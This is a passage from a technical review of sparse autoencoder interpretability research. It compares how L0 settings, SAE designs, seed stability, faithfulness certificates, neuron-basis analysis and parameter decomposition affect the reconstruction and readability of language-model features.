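The error is lowest at *t* = *q*, where it equals *q*(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.5, mixing reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.25. If the SAE could use two features, B would have its own feature and mixing would only do harm.

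Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and an SAE with the correct dictionary had 4.88, so anyone using the old plot to choose between them would have rejected the correct one.

Setting L0 too high also failed. At an L0 of 18, some features mixed several concepts, though many were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged every feature. A high L0 probably fails because, when many features can be active at once, a bad dictionary can reconstruct activations about as well as a good one. In the extreme case, principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, can reconstruct every activation perfectly by using about as many components as the activation has entries, regardless of what those components mean.

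The true features of a real model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. Most features should be irrelevant to any given token, so the activation should have almost no component along their directions. Mixed features make those components larger. On the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

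The figure of 200 is less certain than the result on artificial data, and that result depends on the assumption that a network has a definite set of concepts with perpendicular directions. There may not be one correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some features in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

If the right L0 is roughly 200, though, faithfulness and legibility conflict in a new way. An accurate account of a single token would list about 200 features, which is a lot to read. Lowering L0 would shorten the list but also change what the features mean.

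### One SAE for many sparsity levels

A method called HierarchicalTopK eases part of this conflict. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, published it three months before *Sparse but Wrong*, so it isn't a reply, but it bears on the same choice. Their SAE ranks its active features by strength. Training measures the error using only the strongest feature, then the strongest two, and so on up to 128, and minimises the average:

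loss = (1/128) Σ ‖*x* − *x̂*ⱼ‖², summed from *j* = 1 to 128.

The analyst can then choose any L0 up to 128 after training. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features, this one SAE matched or beat the reconstruction of top-k and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at 128 as at 32, while the other two designs tended to become less interpretable as L0 rose. The extra terms added almost no training time.

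With this method, the trade-off between reconstruction and the readability of individual features nearly disappears between L0 values of 32 and 128, so much of that trade-off must have come from how SAEs were trained. The trade-off between reconstruction and the number of active features remains, since the SAE still reconstructs activations less accurately with 32 active features than with 128. The interpretability score is computed for each feature separately, so it doesn't measure how much effort it takes to read 128 of them together.

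HierarchicalTopK may also cause the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe. In the example with concepts A and B, the one-feature term is lowest at *t* = *q*, while the two-feature term is lowest at *t* = 0. With *q* = 0.5, their average is lowest at *t* = 1/3, so A's feature would contain some of B even when the analyst later allows two features. Balagansky and colleagues tested one language model with automated scores, which can't show whether this mixing happens. A test on artificial data could settle the question because the concepts would be known.

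### Do random features score as well?

All these comparisons depend on the assumption that a higher score means better features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tests that assumption in two ways.

The first experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 concepts present at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and L0. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But top-k SAEs found 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found only 7–9%, usually the most common ones. When every concept was equally common, top-k found 99.9% and BatchTopK found three of the 3,200. A correct L0 therefore does not ensure that an SAE will find the concepts when so many share so few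 dimensions.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. One version had a frozen decoder, so its features wrote in random directions. Another had a frozen encoder, so random directions determined when each feature fired. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

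The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But their directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. That allows for substantial learning, since two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

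The fully frozen versions are a fairer test of chance, and most of them did clearly worse than fully trained SAEs. At an L0 of 160, a trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, against 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. On RAVEL, BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.57–0.62 with frozen decoders and 0.72–0.74 after full training. The exception was sparse probing, where BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 225 scored 0.70 with or without a frozen decoder. Among tens of thousands of features, one will probably track a given concept by chance, so a lead on sparse probing is weak evidence for any design, including Matryoshka. The four tests did not cover absorption or spurious correlation removal, where the Matryoshka lead was largest.

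### Can anyone certify that an SAE is faithful?

Loss recovered is an average over a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, instead derive a statistical guarantee. They replace a layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and use the result to calculate an upper limit on the original model's loss. With unlimited test data, the limit is

*R* + *ε* + Δ*η*.

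Here *R* is the loss with the SAE in place, *ε* is the average change in loss that the SAE causes, and *η* is the share of inputs that need a feature not seen in an earlier calibration sample. Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. A certificate counts as informative here if the limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for this model.

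| Llama-3-8B layer | *R* (bits) | *ε* (bits) | *η* | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.009 | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 0.020 | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.052 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.020 | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 7.17 |

No amount of data could certify the SAEs tested at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16. The SAEs at later layers passed, as did those for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. The layer made much less difference in GPT-2.

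An SAE can pass even if it often changes the model's predictions. The layer 20 SAE passes, but with it in place the model's most likely next token matches the original's only 36% of the time. At layer 30, the figure is 67%. Failing does not prove that an SAE is unfaithful, because the limit counts the damage twice, once in *R* and again in *ε*. The raw losses are more informative than the pass or fail result. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits, and the layer 4 SAE raises it to about 15.7. Some of that increase may come from the test itself, which kept only the largest feature values even for SAEs that were not trained that way. The certificate also covers only the model's predictions, so an SAE could pass with features that nobody understands.

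### Mixed meanings in the features that matter most

Automated interpretability scores usually give every feature equal weight, although some contribute far more than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a feature's dominance as its average share of the total activation on a token. Across the paper's SAEs, the ten features that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

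A test called DAME scores features separately by dominance. It also gives a language model a harder task than the usual one of predicting whether a feature fires. The model sees a feature's description and three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation, and has to put them in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. For all 80 artificial features tested, DAME scored the correct description above one that swapped medium and high activation, while tests based on whether a feature fires did so for at most 22.

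Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small and appeared in only 65% of the SAEs, but it persisted when they compared features that fired equally often. The gap was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs and 4.0 for Matryoshka SAEs, and was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs.

The most dominant quarter of features also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature, counting pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired together on only seven tokens in the sample, but their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction made the model favour the same next word. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. Sharding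 splits one direction among several features that fire in different contexts, whereas absorption leaves a general feature inactive in some contexts where it should fire. An analyst who reads only the descriptions of sharded features would take them for different concepts.

DAME also ranks a different SAE first. P-annealing SAEs scored 67.1% on their most dominant features, against 61.6% for Matryoshka and 61.5% for BatchTopK, although they came second to last for reconstruction at low L0 in SAEBench. The SAEs in this comparison differed in sparsity as well as design, so the higher score may not be due to P-annealing itself.

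## Is there one correct set of features, and does retraining find it?

Choosing among SAEs would be easier if a network had one correct set of features. Researchers could judge each SAE by how much of the set it had found, and they would expect SAEs to become more alike as they improved. Paulo and Belrose describe the safety hope behind this idea, which is that a full list of a model's features might let someone check a property such as "a model will never lie".

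Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the features in a single correct set "canonical units". Such a set is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones).

### Small dictionaries miss things

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer, a method they call stitching. Suppose the smaller SAE has no feature for a concept that is present at strength 2. The missing concept adds 4 to the squared error, and inserting the right feature removes that error. If the smaller SAE already represents the concept, the inserted feature adds it a second time and the error rises from 0 to 4. The change in error therefore shows whether a feature adds information or repeats it.

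Most of their SAEs came from one layer of GPT-2 Small and had between 768 and 98,304 features. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with the 768-feature SAE. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.589 higher on tokens where this feature fires than on other tokens, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger SAE.

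Leask and colleagues turned the 768-feature SAE into a 12,288-feature one in stages, by inserting new features and swapping repeated ones for their counterparts. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average. The error was still falling at the largest sizes, from 1.21 with 49,152 features to 1.14 with 98,304, so there was no sign that even the largest SAE was complete.

### Large dictionaries combine things

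A larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's features rather than only add to them. Suppose a network has separate directions for three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can describe a blue square using two of them, one for blue and one for square. With nine features, it can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square needs only one. Activating one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, which is also why absorption occurs. The larger SAE then has a "blue square" feature but no feature for blue.

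Leask and colleagues looked for compound features with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They described the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 2,304 meta-features, using about four per direction. The meta-SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

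A language model shown only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so large SAEs seem to combine pieces that small ones represent separately.

This is weaker evidence about the network itself. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its training forces it to describe each direction with a few reusable pieces, whether or not the network uses those pieces separately. For example, it split a feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, which seem more like things associated with Android than components of the concept.

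Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose. They advise analysts to try several sizes on the task at hand and keep the one that works best. Their methods can't predict which size that will be.

### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that a correct set may exist. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed list of *M*. If every combination of *K* directions occurs, with strengths that vary freely, the list is unique in a strong sense. No other list of sufficiently distinct directions can describe every activation exactly using fewer than *K* at a time, and any list with fewer than *M* directions needs at least 2*K* at a time.

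The colours and shapes don't meet the theorem's condition about combinations, because colour and shape always appear at equal strength and no object has two colours. That is how the nine-feature dictionary can use only one feature per object, which the theorem would rule out if the condition held. If blue could be present at strength 3 and square at strength 1, the "blue square" direction would no longer fit.

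According to another theorem in the paper, a dictionary too small to hold the whole list of directions should still recover the most common ones, given a suitable L0. Many features of a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one. The experiments used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which doesn't look for sparse codes, the overlap was never more than 15%.

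The theory also predicts that a general feature lost in a medium-sized SAE will return in a large one. A feature for text starting with "a" did return, but it was no longer lost in between when the experimenters gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. Some of the splitting in other studies may therefore come from setting L0, the number of active features, too low. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared had an L0 of only about 35 to 44.

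These results support a common core of features, at least in embedding models, but not a complete list, because 30% of the small SAEs' directions did not persist and agreement across seeds fell as the dictionaries grew.

### Each design assumes a shape for concepts

An SAE can find only the kinds of concept its design allows. A top-k SAE uses the same number of features for every token, as if every token involved equally many concepts. Most SAEs also allow only positive strengths, so a scale from hot to cold needs two features pointing in opposite directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work that found many such opposed pairs in trained dictionaries.

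Standard SAEs also assume that a concept is a single direction, along which it can only get stronger or weaker. But some concepts need more than one dimension. For example, Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of GPT-2 features whose reconstructions of weekday names form a circle, which requires two dimensions.

Suppose a dictionary represents points spread evenly around a circle using three features, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Any point on the circle is a positive mixture of at most two of them. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° would work equally well. Each direction in one set is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two training runs could therefore learn sets with no matching features at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and others that analysts should expect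 such differences between seeds whenever a concept has several dimensions.

### How to match features across seeds

Two SAEs list their features in arbitrary orders, so researchers have to pair the features before they can count how many the SAEs share. Paulo and Belrose choose their pairs with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximises the total cosine similarity. Here are invented similarities between two features from run A and two from run B:

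| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.20. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses these pairs. Both count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, but neither does at 0.9.

A simpler method matches each feature with its nearest neighbour, so several features can share a partner. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods matched almost the same set of features in their SAEs, so the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of method.

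A cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46°, is far above chance in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, where two random directions almost never have a similarity above 0.15. But it is a loose standard for calling two features the same, because about half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable features fell for every type of SAE they compared. The ranking of the types stayed the same, so comparisons between types are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

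Features with similar directions can have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs of features pass an output test, which compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11.

### What one training run leaves out

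Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with a different random seed. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the trend suggested it would level off above zero. Longer training increased the overlap between runs.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on the automated interpretability test, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in another run was only 0.10. A single SAE will probably miss some meaningful features that another seed would have found.

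An analyst can partly predict from a single SAE training run which features will reappear in others. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* combines six statistics from one run into a score that ranks a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Ranking features by how often they fire gets the order right only 61% of the time.

### What persists when single features do not

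Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their main setting, a top-k SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, 45–52% of features were stable and 8–10% were unstable, depending on the experiment. The unstable share was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. More training lowered the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

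The unstable features have less effect on the model. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the experimenters removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Unstable features also tend to track spelling rather than meaning. "Substring" appears in 39% of their descriptions and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%.

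Retraining does recover the region that the unstable features occupy. Together, the unstable directions from one run span a space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones do. That space accounts for the unstable directions from another run almost as well as for those from the first. Different seeds seem to divide the same region differently, as in the circle example.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in an artificial test. They built activations from 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature for the concepts in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The test doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

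In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still got high automated interpretability scores, as in the earlier work on untrained models, but a much smaller share were stable. So a stability check can expose a failure that the usual interpretability score misses. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because every run might make the same mistake. For example, if L0 is too low, runs with different seeds could all learn the same mixture of two concepts.

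### Which designs give up reconstruction for stability

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ReLU with penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
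| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, SAE designs that reconstruct more accurately are less stable. The ordinary SAE, which came last for reconstruction in SAEBench, is easily the most stable. The same trade-off appears within the top-k design, where raising *k* from 32 to 80 increased the variance explained from 86.2% to 90.2% but reduced the share of stable features from 61.9% to 49.9%.

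Researchers disagree about which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose also found top-k SAEs less stable than ordinary ones, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that a team led by Song found the opposite in the settings it chose. Differences in the number of dead features (those that never fire) may explain part of the disagreement.

### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

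Archetypal SAEs were an early attempt to make dictionaries repeatable. The method first groups the activations into clusters, then requires each feature's direction to equal or stay close to a weighted average of the cluster centres. This keeps the features near the data. The designers reported much better agreement between runs.

Brzozowski and Chung traced that agreement to the starting point. The clustering gives the same centres every time, and training begins with one feature at each centre, so two runs start with identical dictionaries. Agreement at the end may only mean that neither run moved far. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs that start differently become more alike.

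They changed the constraint and the starting point one at a time to isolate the effect of each. The distances below are 1 minus the average cosine similarity between matched features, so lower values mean closer agreement.

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: *R*² | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
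| Top-k, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary top-k SAE that started from the cluster centres was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed activations better. In a further test on Pythia-160M, the archetypal SAEs started from different random mixtures of the centres, and the archetypal constraint slowed convergence between runs. The distance between archetypal runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance between ordinary top-k runs fell to 0.17.

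Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose the average activation is (10, 0), and two features point to (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their similarity is 0.98, but if we subtract the average, they point in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung found that subtracting the average reduced the typical similarity between cluster centres in Pythia-160M from 0.36 to almost zero.

The experiments covered one layer of a small language model and images from a single class, without a search for better settings, so the archetypal constraint might help elsewhere. Shared starting points are a more general problem. Paulo and Belrose raise it about an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, because every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Two teams could always get identical features by sharing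 one trained SAE, but that agreement would not be evidence that the features are correct.

### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect accuracy and stability to improve together. Two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct activations with little error, features active on the same or paired inputs have nearly perpendicular directions, and features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these conditions, the disagreement between the SAEs shrinks to zero as their reconstruction error does.

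The theorem covers both the directions and the codes, because two SAEs with the same dictionary could still describe one token differently, as in the earlier example with dates, city names and computer code.

Nelson and colleagues modified the top-k SAE by allowing negative feature strengths, penalising overlap between the directions of features that are active together, and replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one. On artificial data with random concept directions, the three changes together reduced the error from 0.447 to 0.001 and raised the average similarity between matched directions from 0.606 to 0.999.

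The results on Pythia-160M were different:

| Version | Error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new SAEs have lower error and improved stability, but no version improved on top-k in all three columns. The two versions with more stable directions had higher error, and the version with the lowest error had the least stable directions. That version reduced the numerical difference between two runs' codes from 0.492 to 0.297 on Pythia-160M, but did not reduce it on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to optimisation, meaning that training still reaches different solutions from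 different starting points.

### Aligned training and weight penalties

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who tested archetypal SAEs, propose a simpler change in *Aligned Training*. They point out that a feature's encoder and decoder directions can drift apart in ordinary training, and that many features end up with the two almost perpendicular. Aligned training forces their inner product to equal 1, so if only that feature's concept is present, at strength 5, the encoder outputs 5 before adding any bias.

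In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, aligned SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary ones at the same L0. This held for all three dictionary sizes and all four sparsity levels tested. In dictionaries of about 4,000 features, alignment reduced the share of dead features from about 20% to almost none. For SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, separate runs also agreed more closely throughout training.

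Of the single-run methods, this one has the strongest evidence for improving both reconstruction accuracy and stability. But the evidence for stability is narrower than the evidence for accuracy. It rests on the average similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in another run. Dead features may lower that average in ordinary SAEs, because they stop learning at different random places. Some of the gain might therefore come from fewer dead features rather than greater agreement among the working ones.

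In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights and trained top-k SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds. With the penalty, the share of live features that strictly matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. These percentages exclude dead features, so they depend on which features are counted.

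But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features. At *k* = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of shared features roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of the full dictionary) to about 600 (35% of the remaining features), even though the share rose more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones. They left that comparison for later work.

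### Do stability and reconstruction conflict?

Most changes to a single training run that made features more stable on real activations also made reconstruction worse. The size of this trade-off in current methods depends on the design. In the GPT-2 comparison, a JumpReLU SAE and a top-k SAE both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 60% of the JumpReLU SAE's features were stable, compared with 50% of the top-k SAE's. The JumpReLU SAE used more features per token, with an L0 of 93 compared with 80.

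Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off more completely by combining runs. They trained SAEs from several seeds, pooled the features, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary top-k SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its automated interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while its score for targeted probe perturbation fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

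Accuracy and stability are compatible, since a much more stable dictionary with nearly all the accuracy exists. Ordinary training from a single seed doesn't reliably find it. Pooling requires several training runs and discards features that few seeds find. Most of those features matter little to the model's predictions on ordinary text, but someone looking for a rare behaviour would have reason to examine them before discarding them.

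When a concept fills a plane, pooling results from several training runs can't show which directions are correct, because many sets of directions describe the plane equally well. Analysts could agree to use one set, but another would be just as accurate. It is better to report the plane itself, which another team could find again with a different seed.

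## Do neurons, weight components or built-in concepts avoid the conflict?

Reconstruction error and disagreement between seeds both come from training a separate network, the SAE, to approximate the model. An analyst can skip that step and study the model's own neurons. An analyst can also split the model's weights instead of its activations, or train the model from the start to use concepts that already have names.

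### Neurons

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number passed to the second matrix is the activation of one MLP neuron. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and output direction *w*ᵢ, the block's output is Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, with no reconstruction error. Everyone who studies the same model also gets the same neurons.

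Earlier studies of circuits often treated the entries of the block's output as neurons and found them a poor basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that using the activations between the block's weight matrices instead gives circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest the reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meanings with single neurons.

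Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the right and wrong verbs' scores, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. Faithfulness is calculated like loss recovered, but with this gap in place of the loss. It is 0 when every neuron is at its average and 1 when the circuit's gap matches the full model's.

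About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness. Circuits of SAE features needed to be about as large. Neurons did somewhat worse than SAE features under an older ranking method, but a better method closed the gap, so some of the SAEs' apparent advantage came from how researchers ranked neurons and features.

A list of 200 neurons is still a long explanation of a choice between "is" and "are". Arora and colleagues concede that reasonably complete circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons. They manually selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

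### Are most neurons readable?

In late 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire made a much broader claim about neurons. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, claims that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but notes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single thing.

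A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why that last choice matters. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. By the older standard the neuron is polysemantic, because these inputs are unrelated. But it has a clear function when judged by what it adds to the output, since in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this output standard in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

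*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of many small modules called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic.

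AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fired in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

The sparsity figure looks less impressive as a count of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 7.8% Goodfire kept is 320 of 4,096 neurons, and that the test left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, or more than 800 per layer, compared with 20 to 200 active features for the most readable SAEs.

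inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models at the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron may be readable while the full account of a token grows far beyond what anyone could read.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a study of twelve models, found that units in these models tend to respond to one concept at a time, and more so when the model uses fewer experts at once. But a neuron that receives only one kind of token will look selective whatever it computes. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much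 of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

The choice of text raises a similar problem for every kind of neuron. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in new situations, and proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, odd tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Analysts who study the same neurons can therefore describe them differently if they use different text. A description based on ordinary web text could be accurate for that text and still miss what the neuron does during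 a jailbreak.

Neurons still have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### Splitting the weights

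A neuron-by-neuron account is exact but long, and it covers only the MLP blocks. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025) looked for a shorter exact account by decomposing the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components *P*₁, …, *P*_C, each of which can span many neurons and layers.

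Training has three aims, each with its own loss. Braun and colleagues call the first faithfulness, in the narrow sense that the components must add up to the original weights:

*L*_faithfulness = mean squared difference between θ and Σ *P*_c

Minimality means that the network should need few components on any one input. For each input, APD estimates how much every component affects the output, adds up the *k* most important ones, and runs the network with only those weights. The loss is the difference *D* between the two outputs:

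*L*_minimality = *D*(output with all weights, output with the top *k* components)

Simplicity means that each component should do as little as possible. The loss adds up the singular values λ of the matrices in the active components, each raised to a power *p* between 0 and 1:

*L*_simplicity = Σ λ^*p*

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, so a matrix with only one non-zero singular value responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction.

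All three aims are necessary. The whole network, treated as one component, adds up correctly and uses only one component per input, but it is not simple. Without the requirement that components add up to the network's weights, training could produce small components that give the right outputs but are unrelated to those weights. The power *p* discourages splitting one mechanism into weak copies. With *p* = 0.5, one active component with a singular value of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two with singular values of 0.5 have a total penalty of 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41.

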